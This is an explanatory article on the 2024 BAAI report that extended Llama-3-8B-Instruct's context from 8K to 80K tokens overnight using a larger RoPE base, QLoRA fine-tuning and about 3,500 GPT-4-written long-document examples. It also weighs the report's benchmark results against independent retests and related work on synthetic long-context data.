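# "Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight": the 2024 BAAI report on cheap long-context training

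## What problem did the report set out to solve?

In April 2024, Zhang, Shao and colleagues reported in *Extending Llama-3's Context Ten-Fold Overnight* that they had raised the context length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from about 8,000 tokens to about 80,000. The model is a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and Meta lets anyone download its weights. The training took eight hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the team credited the result mainly to about 3,500 long training examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The seven authors worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, and at Renmin University of China.

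### Context length and the cost of attention

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context length is the number of tokens it can handle at once, and everything counts towards it, including instructions, attached documents and the conversation so far. Meta's first LLaMA models had a context length of 2,048 tokens, Llama 2 had 4,096 and Llama 3 had about 8,000. In English, 8,000 tokens is about 6,000 words, the length of a long magazine article, and 80,000 tokens is enough for a short novel.

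Beyond the limit, a model's output tends to break down completely. *LongLoRA and LongAlpaca for Long-context LLMs*, a set of conference slides by Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which a model with a 4,096-token limit received about 30,000 tokens of a Harry Potter novel and a question about the book, and produced only a line break.

The obvious remedy is to train on longer texts, but this takes much more computation because of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query and another token's key gives a score, which sets how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's result. Since every pair of tokens needs a score, the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Chen, Qian and colleagues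 (2023) pointed out in *LongLoRA* that 8,192 tokens require 16 times the attention computation of 2,048. Likewise, going from 8K to 80K tokens multiplies it by 100.

Computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the text's length, so attention takes up a larger share as the text gets longer. In Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues measured attention's share at 24.5% for a text of 8K tokens and 72.2% for one of 64K. This eightfold increase in length raised the total computation for a single pass about 22-fold.

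These counts overstate the slowdown in practice, though. Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, timed the training of Llama 2 7B and found that it took only about three times as long on 80K-token texts as on 4K-token texts, for the same total number of tokens. Most of the time was spent moving data between processors and memory, and the amount of data moved grows no faster than the length of the texts.

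### Why a model fails past its training length

Attention scores by themselves carry no information about word order, so a model needs some way to mark where each token stands. Llama models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and in each head the query and the key are lists of d numbers, with d equal to 128 in the Llama models discussed here. RoPE groups these numbers into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it. For a token at position p, pair i turns by the angle

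p · b^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

where b is a constant called the base. The original value of b was 10,000, and Llama 3 uses 500,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token and so completes a circle about every six tokens. Each later pair turns more slowly than the one before. Because query and key rotate by the same rule, the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them and not on where in the text they stand.

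Pair i takes 2π · b^(2i/d) tokens to make a full turn, which Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) call its wavelength in *YaRN*. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, traced the failure on long texts to the pairs with long wavelengths. A pair that completes a turn within the training length passes through every angle during training, so longer texts only repeat those angles. A slower pair covers only part of its circle. Longer texts then rotate it to angles for which training never adjusted the model's weights, and the attention scores become unreliable. They calculated that 92 of Llama 2's 128 dimensions complete a turn within the training length and 36 do not.

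The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) gives their formula in a form that works for any base. The number of dimensions that complete a turn is 2⌈(d/2) · log_b(T/2π)⌉, where T is the training length and the brackets mean rounding up. For Llama 3, with T = 8,192 and b = 500,000, this gives 70 dimensions, or 35 pairs out of 64. The other 29 pairs don't complete a turn within the training length. The slowest would need about 2.6 million tokens for one turn. It moves by little more than one degree across 8K tokens and about eleven degrees across 80K, so nearly all of the larger arc is absent from the original training.

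By mid-2023, it was clear that a model could fail badly on texts longer than those it was trained on. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts the next token. LLaMA 7B scored 7.20 on texts of 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 on texts of 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. It could not answer a question at position 3,000 even when the relevant sentence was only a hundred tokens earlier. They explained this with a numerical demonstration that a sum of rotations can fit modest attention scores throughout the training range and still exceed 8,000 just outside it.

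One remedy is to raise the base. A larger base slows the rotation, so even at a distance of many thousands of tokens, a slow pair reaches only an angle that already occurred in training. Liu and colleagues turned this into a formula for the longest usable text at a given base. With a base of 1,000,000, they extended Llama 2's context past 100K tokens, as judged by perplexity, by training on texts of only 4K tokens. A later review, *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), cautions against treating the formula as a hard limit across models. The BAAI team also raised the base, then fine-tuned the model.

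### Fine-tuning on less memory

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the GPUs must hold the weights, a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to change it) and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, or about 12 bytes per parameter. At the same rate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 96 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold.

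Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs when it adapts to a new task is simple in a mathematical sense: a matrix of low rank can express it. They therefore froze each weight matrix W and trained an addition to it,

W + BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and the rank r is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, a 256th as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model, and afterwards one can add BA into W and run the result at the original speed. The frozen weights need no gradients and no running averages of their own. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

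The frozen weights take up most of the remaining memory, and QLoRA shrinks them. Dettmers and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The software expands each weight matrix to 16 bits when a calculation uses it, and passes gradients back through it to the small matrices A and B, which stay in 16-bit form. The 65-billion-parameter model then fitted in under 48 GB, and in their tests quality matched that of 16-bit fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights took up about 5 GB and the LoRA matrices 26 MB. They also found that 9,000 well-chosen examples made a better chatbot than 450,000 from a larger collection, an early sign that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples might work well.

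None of this reduces the memory or time that attention itself requires. When Chen and colleagues ran plain LoRA on Llama 2 7B for their LongLoRA paper, lengthening the training texts from 8K to 64K raised GPU memory from 25.7 to 71.1 GB and training time from 6 to 92.5 hours. Full fine-tuning at 64K ran out of memory.

Plain LoRA also worked poorly for long contexts. At 32K tokens it reached a perplexity of 11.44, against 8.08 for full fine-tuning, and raising the rank as far as 256 did not help. Perplexity fell to 8.12, nearly matching full fine-tuning, when training also included the embedding layer (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the normalization layers, which together make up at most about 2% of the model.

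### What longer contexts cost in early 2024

By the time Llama 3 appeared, researchers had been reducing the computing resources needed for long contexts for about a year. Fine-tuning on longer texts alone worked very slowly. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, found that more than 10,000 training batches raised LLaMA's effective limit only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Their alternative, position interpolation, extends a model from length L to L′ by replacing each position p with p · L/L′, which keeps the angles in the position encoding within the range seen in training. The model then needs brief fine-tuning to get used to the tighter spacing, and a thousand steps sufficed for up to 32,768 tokens. Training still took 32 high-end A100 GPUs for most of the 8K models and 128 for the rest, mainly because of memory.

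Squeezing every pair equally makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring tokens apart, because it relies on the fast pairs to do this. Peng and colleagues therefore designed YaRN to leave the fast pairs unchanged, squeeze the slow ones fully, and squeeze those in between partially. They extended Llama 2's context to 128K tokens with a total of 600 training steps, using less than 0.1% as much data as the original pretraining.

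LongLoRA reduced the computation needed for attention during training. It splits a long text into groups and computes attention only within each group. In half of the attention heads, the groups are shifted by half a group's length so that information can cross the boundaries. After training, the model returns to full attention. With this method and the improved LoRA, Chen and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 100K tokens on a single machine with eight A100s. In work similar to what the BAAI team would later do, they also fine-tuned a 16K version on questions and answers about long documents, using some 0.3 billion tokens, in about four hours on one such machine. Others had already added 4-bit weights. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes LongQLoRA, which used them to extend context with less computing than LongLoRA.

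Fu and colleagues showed in February 2024 that perplexity was a poor guide to how well a model retrieves information from a long text. By that measure, extending a model's context had seemed to take little compute. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must recall one irrelevant sentence hidden somewhere in a long text. On texts of up to 128K tokens, a YaRN model scored 57.4 and LongLoRA 70.0, compared with 87.1 for GPT-4 Turbo. They also trained two models on different mixtures of data and got nearly the same prediction error from both, but one was far better at finding the hidden sentence.

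Their own recipe scored 88.0 with Llama 2 7B and relied mainly on more data, chosen more carefully. It continued ordinary pretraining, updating every weight, on a mixture that kept the original balance of sources but favoured the longer documents within each source. About 500 million tokens brought out most of the retrieval ability within the 80K training length. At 5 billion tokens the model could also handle texts between 80K and 128K, but at 10 billion its ability beyond 80K began to decline. They recommended 1 to 5 billion tokens, and training on 5 billion took five days on eight A100s.

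They presented this as a small amount of training, and by the standards of the time it was. Earlier teams had continued pretraining on 400 billion tokens or more, believing that a model had to learn to handle long texts as a new ability. Fu and colleagues argued that a model mostly has the ability already from pretraining on short texts, and needs only a little further training to use it. That training still took billions of tokens. *ChatQA 2* (2024) used 8 billion to extend the context of Llama 3 itself from 8K to 128K that summer.

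Zhang and colleagues opened their report by complaining that most existing methods needed "significant compute and resources". They cited seven works but gave no figures for what any of them required. One was the team's own *Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an add-on module to condense the stored keys and values of a long text. The complaint fits position interpolation, which used 128 GPUs. It is harder to apply to LongLoRA or Fu's recipe, which each ran on a single eight-GPU machine, as did the BAAI training.

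Fu's team had extended base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The team noted that there seemed to be no open instruction-tuned model with a 100K context, and suggested fine-tuning at such lengths as a next step, now that long training had turned out cheaper than people thought. The BAAI team tried to lengthen the context of a model that already followed instructions, using a few thousand questions and answers and training for a night instead of a working week.

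## How did the training recipe work?

Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about books and long papers requires example questions with correct answers. People write these slowly because they must first read the whole text, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write them. They then raised the RoPE base of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned the model with QLoRA on GPT-4's examples and two existing datasets. The result was Llama-3-8B-Instruct-80K-QLoRA, called the 80K model below.

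### The examples that GPT-4 wrote

The team made about 3,500 examples of three kinds, all with contexts of 64K to 80K tokens.

For single-detail questions, GPT-4 received a segment of fewer than 4,096 tokens from a book or paper and wrote several questions and answers about it. In training, Llama-3 received the entire book or paper along with the questions, so it had to find the right passage in a text at least 15 times as long as the segment.

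Suppose a 70,000-token novel has a 3,000-token passage near the middle in which a ferryman's daughter hides a letter in the kitchen clock. GPT-4 receives only this passage and writes a question, "Where does the ferryman's daughter hide the letter?", and an answer, "In the kitchen clock." The training example consists of the full novel, the question and the answer. GPT-4 doesn't have to process the other 67,000 tokens, which keeps the method cheap but also lets in errors. If the daughter moves the letter to the barn forty pages later, the example trains the model to give an answer that is at best incomplete. Zhang and colleagues describe no step that would catch such cases.

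Multi-detail questions require facts from several places. For some, GPT-4 wrote questions that combine information from different parts of one coherent text, such as a book or a long paper. For others, it wrote questions about how a group of separate texts were similar and how they differed. The team sorted a large corpus into clusters of similar texts and drew each group from a single cluster. Without the clustering, many of the texts would have had too little in common for a useful comparison.

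For the remaining examples, GPT-4 wrote a biography of each main character in a book. The relevant passages can be anywhere in the book, so the model being trained has to gather many of them and put them in order.

The team joined all the questions about one text into a single conversation, with the text at the start. Nearly all the computation goes into processing the long text, so extra questions add very little.

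### The full mixture and its size

The team combined these examples with 5,000 random samples from RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data used to train the first LLaMA models. The samples were meant to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new material. The team also added LongAlpaca, a set of 12,000 examples from the creators of LongLoRA. About 9,000 are questions and answers about long texts. The other 3,000 are short instructions, included so that a model does not get worse at ordinary requests. This brought the total to 20,500 examples.

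GPT-4's examples make up only 17% of that number but most of the tokens. Their exact share of the tokens is hard to determine because the published figures are inconsistent. *Flora* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on building long training examples out of short ones, reports that the average example in the BAAI mixture is 14K tokens long, measured with Llama 3's tokenizer. That implies about 280 million tokens in total. The table compares this total with an estimate for each part.

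| Part of the mixture | Examples | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's examples | 3,500 | 64K to 80K | 224 to 280 million |
| LongAlpaca | 12,000 | 9.4K on average | 113 million |
| RedPajama | 5,000 | not stated | unknown |
| Whole mixture | about 20,000 | 14K on average | 280 million |

The first two parts alone come to between 337 and 393 million tokens. LongAlpaca may account for the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues gave its maximum length as 16K tokens, but the Flora team found examples of up to 70K. If the BAAI team shortened or dropped the longest examples, LongAlpaca contributed fewer tokens than the table implies. With a total of 280 million, GPT-4's examples would then make up at least 80% of the tokens, leaving at most 56 million for everything else, or about 3,300 per example. If LongAlpaca was used at full length, the share from GPT-4's examples was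 closer to two-thirds.

Nearly all of these tokens come from the books, papers and other long texts. GPT-4 wrote only the questions, answers and biographies.

### Slowing the rotation

The team raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 200 million, a factor of 400. In the formula given earlier, with 128 numbers per attention head, this slows the rotation of pair i by a factor of 400^(i/64). Pair 0 turns at the same speed as before, pair 32 turns 20 times more slowly, and pair 63 turns 364 times more slowly.

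Zhang and colleagues did not explain why they chose a base of 200 million, but the following calculation, which is not theirs, indicates that it is large enough for 80K tokens. The 29 pairs that do not complete a turn in the original training are numbers 35 to 63, as Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found in *CoPE*. Pair 35 only just falls short, reaching 6.26 of the 6.28 radians in a full turn. The table gives the angle that three of these pairs reach at the end of a text.

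| Pair | 8,192 tokens, old base | 81,920 tokens, old base | 81,920 tokens, new base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 359° | 3,588° | 135° |
| 50 | 16.6° | 166° | 1.5° |
| 63 | 1.15° | 11.5° | 0.03° |

The original training covered angles up to those in the 8,192-token column. At the old base, a text ten times as long would take pairs 50 and 63 far outside that range, and pair 35 would go round almost ten times. At the new base, all three stay inside it, and no pair reaches an angle that is new to the model. Pairs 0 to 34 had already passed through every angle in the original training, and pairs from 25 upwards turn more than ten times slower than before, which outweighs the tenfold increase in length.

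A smaller increase would have been enough for this. Liu and colleagues also gave a formula for the smallest base that supports a chosen length, which is about 34 million for Llama 3 at 80K tokens. By the same theory, a base of 200 million should support up to about 218,000 tokens. However, they tested the theory on Llama 2, mainly by measuring perplexity.

There are reasons to prefer a base that is too large over one that is too small. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length (2024)* reports that with too small a base, a model can keep its perplexity low on long texts while losing the ability to retrieve information from them. Li and colleagues also describe how the base affects a model's preference for relevant tokens. If the entries of queries and keys are random and independent, attention favours a token similar to the query over a random one by an amount proportional to

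cos(Δθ₀) + cos(Δθ₁) + … + cos(Δθ₆₃),

where Δ is the distance between the tokens and θᵢ is the angle by which pair i turns per token. At a distance of 80K tokens, pair 50 contributes −0.97 to this sum at the old base and almost 1 at the new one. In other words, it goes from working against a relevant but distant token to working in its favour.

The new base makes the encoding of position less precise. Pair 50 turns by only 1.5 degrees over the whole 80K tokens, so it carries almost no information about a token's position. The model can still use the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens, because these pairs slow down much less. Pair 5, for example, turns only 1.6 times more slowly than before. Position interpolation would have slowed every pair tenfold.

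### Why the model still needed training

Changing the base is not enough by itself, even if every angle appeared in the original training, because the angles now occur in new combinations. Before the change, a distance of 100 tokens produced one fixed set of 64 angles. After it, pair 0 still reaches its old angle at 100 tokens, but pair 32 needs 2,000 tokens to reach the angle it used to reach at 100. This alters attention scores even in short texts. According to Liu and colleagues, the model also overfits to the narrow range of angles that the slow pairs covered in the original training.

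A user raised this question on the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, noting that changing two settings let Llama-3 reach 96K tokens without any training. Zhang and colleagues replied that a larger base alone helps a model find a hidden sentence but does little for question answering or summarization, and makes the model significantly worse at following instructions. On this account, the new base makes distant text accessible, while fine-tuning teaches the model to use that text and restores its ability to follow instructions.

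### The QLoRA settings

The team attached LoRA matrices to four weight matrices in each layer. Three of these produce the queries, keys and values (Q, K and V), and the fourth combines the results of the attention heads (O). They set the rank to 32 and alpha, a scaling constant, to 16. The software multiplies the LoRA addition BA by alpha divided by the rank, which here is one half. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.00005 and fell steadily during training. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 8, for a total of about 2,560 updates.

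Training on texts of 80K tokens takes a lot of memory even with 4-bit weights, so the team used gradient checkpointing, which recomputes some intermediate results instead of storing them. They also used Unsloth, an open-source library for memory-efficient fine-tuning. With both, they didn't have to split the model or a long text across several GPUs. The GPUs were 80 GB A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 for the Chinese market.

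If the mixture held 280 million tokens, the machine processed about 35 million an hour over eight hours. Fu's five-day run processed about 42 million an hour while updating every weight of a slightly smaller model. The BAAI training finished overnight because it used about one-eighteenth as many tokens, not because it processed them faster.

The QLoRA adapters were only a small part of what the team trained. At rank 32, a LoRA adapter for a weight matrix with m inputs and n outputs has 32 × (m + n) parameters. In Llama-3-8B, the query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so their adapters have 262,144 parameters each. The key and value matrices are 4,096 by 1,024, so theirs have 163,840 each. Across all 32 layers, the adapters total 27.3 million parameters, about 0.3% of the model.

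The team also trained the embedding layer, which holds 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. That is another 525.3 million parameters, or 95% of everything they trained. The size of the released adapter file supports this count. At four bytes each, the trained parameters add up to 2.21 GB, the same size as the file in *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-80K-QLoRA*, which Peitian Zhang, the report's first author, uploaded to Hugging Face under the account namespace-Pt.

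Zhang and colleagues trained the embeddings, following the LongLoRA method of Chen and colleagues. This was a minor addition in LongLoRA, but Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so the embeddings make up about 6.5% of the model. LongLoRA also trains the normalization layers, which Zhang and colleagues did not list among the parts they trained.

Chen, Tan and colleagues later used almost the same settings in *Flora*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same base, learning rate and batch size, and also trained the embeddings, but they raised the LoRA rank to 256 and used their own data.

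### What the team released

The trained weights are available under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but they are an adapter and work only with Meta's original model. The steps in the model card, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-80K-QLoRA*, are to load the original model with the base set to 200 million, add the adapter, and merge the two. This value is easy to mistake for an error. In *RoPE freq*, a discussion on the page of an already merged version, maywell asked whether it should be 2 million, and Zhang answered, "Exactly 200e6."

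The card also links to the training code and data. The data is in a 19.4 GB archive that namespace-Pt uploaded to *projects* on Hugging Face. Since 280 million tokens of English take up only about 1 GB as plain text, most of the archive must be something else.

The team had also promised to release the data-generation pipeline, the code and prompts used to make GPT-4's training examples from books and papers. On the model's discussion page, chansurgeplus asked for it in *Regarding the Data Generation Pipeline*, or at least for the exact steps for extracting segments. The team replied that it would come. Someone later asked for news and had received no reply as of November 2025, though the team could have added the pipeline to their code repository without returning to the discussion. Other researchers can repeat the fine-tuning with the released data. To make new examples in the same way,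 for longer texts or other languages, they would also need the pipeline or would have to work out the prompts and the selection of texts themselves.

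## How good was the model, and did the synthetic data make it so?

Zhang and colleagues tested the 80K model on retrieval, question answering and summarization for long documents, and short exam questions. They compared it with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with a rival extension by the company Gradient, Llama-3-8B-Instruct-262k (the "Gradient 262K model"). In the model card for a compressed version, *Llama 3 8B Instruct 80K QLoRA Merged GGUF*, the team linked to instructions for reproducing the results and warned that compression might lower quality.

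### Finding one item in a long text

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers, the 80K model recalled the hidden sentence every time in texts of up to 80K tokens. It also did well between 80K and 128K, on texts longer than any it was trained on. In the second test, topic retrieval, the model received a conversation containing 5 to 70 separate discussions and had to repeat the topic of the first. The original model failed once the conversation passed 9K tokens, while the 80K model was right every time.

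Both tests only require the model to find one item and copy it, and in topic retrieval the item is always at the start. They are also weak evidence that the fine-tuning helped, since the team said that a larger RoPE base alone helps a model find a hidden sentence. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 instruction-tuned models and found that their ranks on the needle test correlated only moderately with their ranks on questions about novels (0.63, where 1 means identical rankings).

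### Questions about documents and books

LongBench is a collection of more realistic tasks in English and Chinese. The two extended models received up to 32K tokens of each text, enough to fit most texts in full, and the original model received up to 8K. In the table, few-shot tasks include worked examples in the prompt, and synthetic tasks are artificial exercises such as picking out a passage.

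| LongBench task type | Original, 8K | Gradient 262K, 32K | 80K model, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 37.33 | 37.29 | 43.57 |
| Questions on several documents | 36.04 | 31.20 | 43.07 |
| Summaries | 26.83 | 26.18 | 28.93 |
| Few-shot tasks | 69.56 | 67.25 | 69.15 |
| Synthetic tasks | 37.75 | 44.25 | 48.50 |
| Code completion | 53.24 | 62.71 | 51.95 |
| Average | 43.20 | 43.73 | 47.19 |

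The team wrote that their model beat the others on everything except code completion, and they suggested adding more code to the training mixture. But the model also scored slightly below the original on few-shot tasks.

Part of the four-point gain over the original may come from the model receiving more of each text. *LongBench* (2023) reports that truncated texts don't contain enough information to complete its tasks. But access to more text can't explain the whole gain, because the Gradient 262K model received just as much and averaged only half a point more than the original. The test also doesn't cover lengths from 32K to 80K.

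For longer texts, the team tested the model on two InfiniteBench tasks, answering questions about English novels and summarizing them. They cut each novel to 80K tokens. Yen and colleagues give typical lengths of 191K tokens for novels in the question task and 154K for those in the summary task, so the model received roughly half of a typical book.

On the book questions, the 80K model scored 30.92, the original 7.00 and the Gradient 262K model 20.30. The team copied GPT-4's score of 22.22 from the InfiniteBench paper instead of running the test, so the prompts may have differed. The BAAI team may also have scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer, usually a name, as Yen and colleagues do. A correct name inside a long sentence would then have scored poorly, and a model trained to answer book questions would have had an advantage.

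The 80K model had plenty of such practice, since many of its training examples were questions about details in books, much like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues did not name the training books or report checking them for overlap with InfiniteBench. The benchmark's creators replaced the characters' names so that a model couldn't score well just by repeating names it had learned from the original novel, but it might still know the plot. Without an overlap check, it's impossible to tell how much of the gain from 7.00 to 30.92 would carry over to unfamiliar books or other kinds of document.

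Surprisingly, the original Llama-3 scored highest on summarization, with 16.40, although it was given only 8K tokens of each novel. The 80K model and GPT-4 both scored 14.73, and the Gradient 262K model scored 10.34. Zhang and colleagues blamed the metric, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives a good summary a lower score if it uses different words.

Yen and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. They scored summaries of novels and legal documents with ROUGE, and also had GPT-4o check them claim by claim against a reference. With 128K tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly above GPT-4o by ROUGE on both sets. In the claim-by-claim check it scored far lower, with 15.3 against 32.9 on one set and 38.8 against 53.5 on the other. But if ROUGE is this unreliable, the 80K model's tie with GPT-4, which the BAAI team cited as a competitive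 result, also means little.

### What happened to short-text ability

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues wrote that their model "well preserves the original capability over short contexts". Their evidence was its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The model scored 64.44, compared with 65.91 for the original Llama 3 and 64.34 for the Gradient 262K model. It scored lower than the original in all four subject groups, with the largest drop in social sciences (75.66 to 73.24). In the results section, the team acknowledged that extending the context may harm short-text ability, but said their model still beat other open models of its size. It did beat Llama-2-7B-Chat (47.22) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (60.10), but the original Llama 3 beat them by more.

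A loss of 1.5 points is small, but MMLU is a weak measure of skills such as writing code or following detailed instructions. In their Flora paper, Chen and colleagues ran five short-text tests, covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Every extended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse than the original, which averaged 46.37. The version trained with their method lost 3 to 4 points, and the other extended models of similar size, including the 80K model, lost at least 8.

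### An independent retest

Chen and colleagues also retested the model on long texts, using 11 of the LongBench tasks. It averaged 46.33, compared with 38.93 for the original and 39.98 for the Gradient 262K model. This supports the BAAI team's finding that their model was the best of the three on LongBench.

The model did much worse on LongBench v2, a harder test whose 503 questions require reasoning about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words as well as finding things in them. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Chen and colleagues trained the LongAlpaca-only model from the same original model, using only the LongAlpaca part of the BAAI mixture.

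| Model | All texts, direct answer | All texts, step-by-step reasoning | Texts under 32K words, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80K model | 27.8 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| LongAlpaca-only model | 28.9 | 26.6 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.0 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
| Gradient 262K | 31.2 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Flora model | 33.4 | 33.2 | 45.0 |

The 80K model answered about 140 questions correctly, while guessing would get about 126. Someone guessing every answer would do at least as well as the model about 8% of the time. The original model produced no usable answers and scored zero.

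Some of the texts were far longer than the model's 80K-token training length, which put it at a disadvantage. But it also had the lowest score in the table on texts under 32K words, or about 43K tokens.

Prompting the 80K model to reason step by step lowered its score by 4.5 points, the largest drop in the comparison. Models without special training in reasoning often gain little from such prompts. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LongBench Pro* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on their benchmark fell from 21.09 to 20.06 when they told it to reason first. The BAAI training may therefore explain only part of the 80K model's drop.

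The ranking in the table is not very firm, because the 80K model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are 11 questions apart and the Flora team was testing its own method against competitors. The test is also hard for much stronger models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 41.0% when answering directly. Still, the results give little sign that the 80K model could reason about long texts rather than just find information in them.

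Further training could improve the model. *LOGO* (2024) used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. It reported that after 16 hours of training on 0.3 billion tokens, using a machine like the BAAI team's, the 80K model performed comparably to GPT-4 on realistic long-text tasks.

### Did GPT-4's examples cause the gains?

Zhang and colleagues credited the longer context mainly to the 3,500 examples from GPT-4, but they did not report testing this by training the model without those examples. They had also raised the RoPE base, trained the embeddings and added two other datasets at the same time, and any of these changes could have contributed.

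The LongAlpaca-only model is the closest thing to an ablation. Chen and colleagues trained it with the same RoPE base, and it scored slightly higher than the 80K model on both benchmarks, with 28.9% against 27.8% on LongBench v2 and 47.56 against 46.33 on the LongBench tasks. Taken at face value, adding the GPT-4 and RedPajama examples to LongAlpaca did not improve performance on either benchmark.

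However, the two training runs differed in more than their data. Chen and colleagues used different training software and adapters eight times as large. If they did not shorten LongAlpaca's longest examples, they also trained their model on texts of up to 70K tokens.

The differences in the scores are also small or hard to interpret. On LongBench v2, the gap is five or six questions. On LongBench, the gap comes entirely from the summaries (22.7 against 15.40), which the benchmark scores with ROUGE. The 80K model is slightly ahead on the other four task types, averaging 54.1 against 53.8. The comparison therefore shows that a model can reach about the same scores without GPT-4's examples, but it doesn't prove that the examples were useless.

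The Flora paper also examines how many long examples a model needs. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of 8,000 examples that differed only in their distribution of lengths. In one set, 1.7% of the examples had 64K to 80K tokens and 82.8% had under 16K. Another set reversed these proportions.

| Share of examples with 64K to 80K tokens | LongBench v2 | LongBench tasks | Short-text tests |
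|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 32.3 | 49.23 | 44.82 |
| 82.8% | 28.7 | 47.96 | 40.65 |

The set with 1.7% very long examples contained only about 136 of them, yet the model trained on it did better on all three measures. This supports the BAAI team's broader point that a model needs few long examples to handle long texts. It also suggests that 3,500 long examples may have been more than necessary, and that a larger share of short examples might have reduced the loss on short texts.

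The work of Chen and colleagues doesn't support the idea that GPT-4 had to write the long training examples. They made theirs without a language model or any books, by joining short, unrelated questions and answers and adding a task, such as answering only the questions that had no answer yet.

### What models learn from synthetic data

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, compared synthetic and real data directly. They extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8K to 32K tokens by raising the RoPE base to about 6.3 million and training LoRA adapters on the attention layers. They did this separately for three tasks, with 1,400 examples for the first and 400 for each of the others:

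- answering a question from one relevant paragraph among many
- answering a question that requires linking three facts from different places
- identifying which two of ten documents support a given statement

The researchers made five synthetic datasets for each task. Some contained realistic text written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o-mini, while others used invented names or repetitive filler, and one had only codes and lists. They tested every model on real examples and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well its answers matched the correct ones.

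| Task | No fine-tuning | Best synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant paragraph | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Three linked facts | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Supporting documents | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On the second and third tasks, 400 synthetic examples nearly doubled the score and brought it close to the score with real data. A few thousand examples from GPT-4 could therefore plausibly produce large gains in the same model. But on the first task, even the best synthetic data barely helped, and fine-tuning on two of the five datasets made the model worse. More realistic data was not reliably better, and a different kind worked best for each task.

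To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at retrieval heads, the attention heads that help a model copy relevant text into its answer. When the model produced a token of the answer, they counted a head as having retrieved it if the head's attention was highest on the same token in the source text. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the correct answer's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over many examples.

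After training on real data for the three-fact task, 129 of the model's 1,024 heads had a score above zero. The number was 112 after training on realistic synthetic data and 74 after training on codes and lists. About four-fifths of the heads in these two smaller groups were also among the 129, so synthetic data trained largely the same heads as real data.

Zhao and colleagues inserted the outputs of shared retrieval heads from the model trained on real data into models trained on synthetic data. On the one-paragraph task, this raised the score of the model trained on codes and lists from 0.48 to 0.73, while inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads raised it only to 0.50. The model trained on codes and lists had evidently learned to use the right heads, but not as well as the model trained on real data. The procedure brought no improvement with the best synthetic datasets for the other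 two tasks.

The BAAI examples used real books and papers, so they were less artificial than most of these and may have worked more like real data. Zhao and colleagues did not test that combination.

Two more training runs would do much to show what caused the gains. The first would use only LongAlpaca and RedPajama, with every other setting unchanged. Without GPT-4's examples, which account for most of the tokens, it would take less than the original eight hours. The second would keep the long books and papers but replace GPT-4's questions with ordinary next-token prediction, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the long texts. The BAAI team's data and code are public, so other researchers could run both.

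## What does the case show about how cheaply long-context ability spreads?

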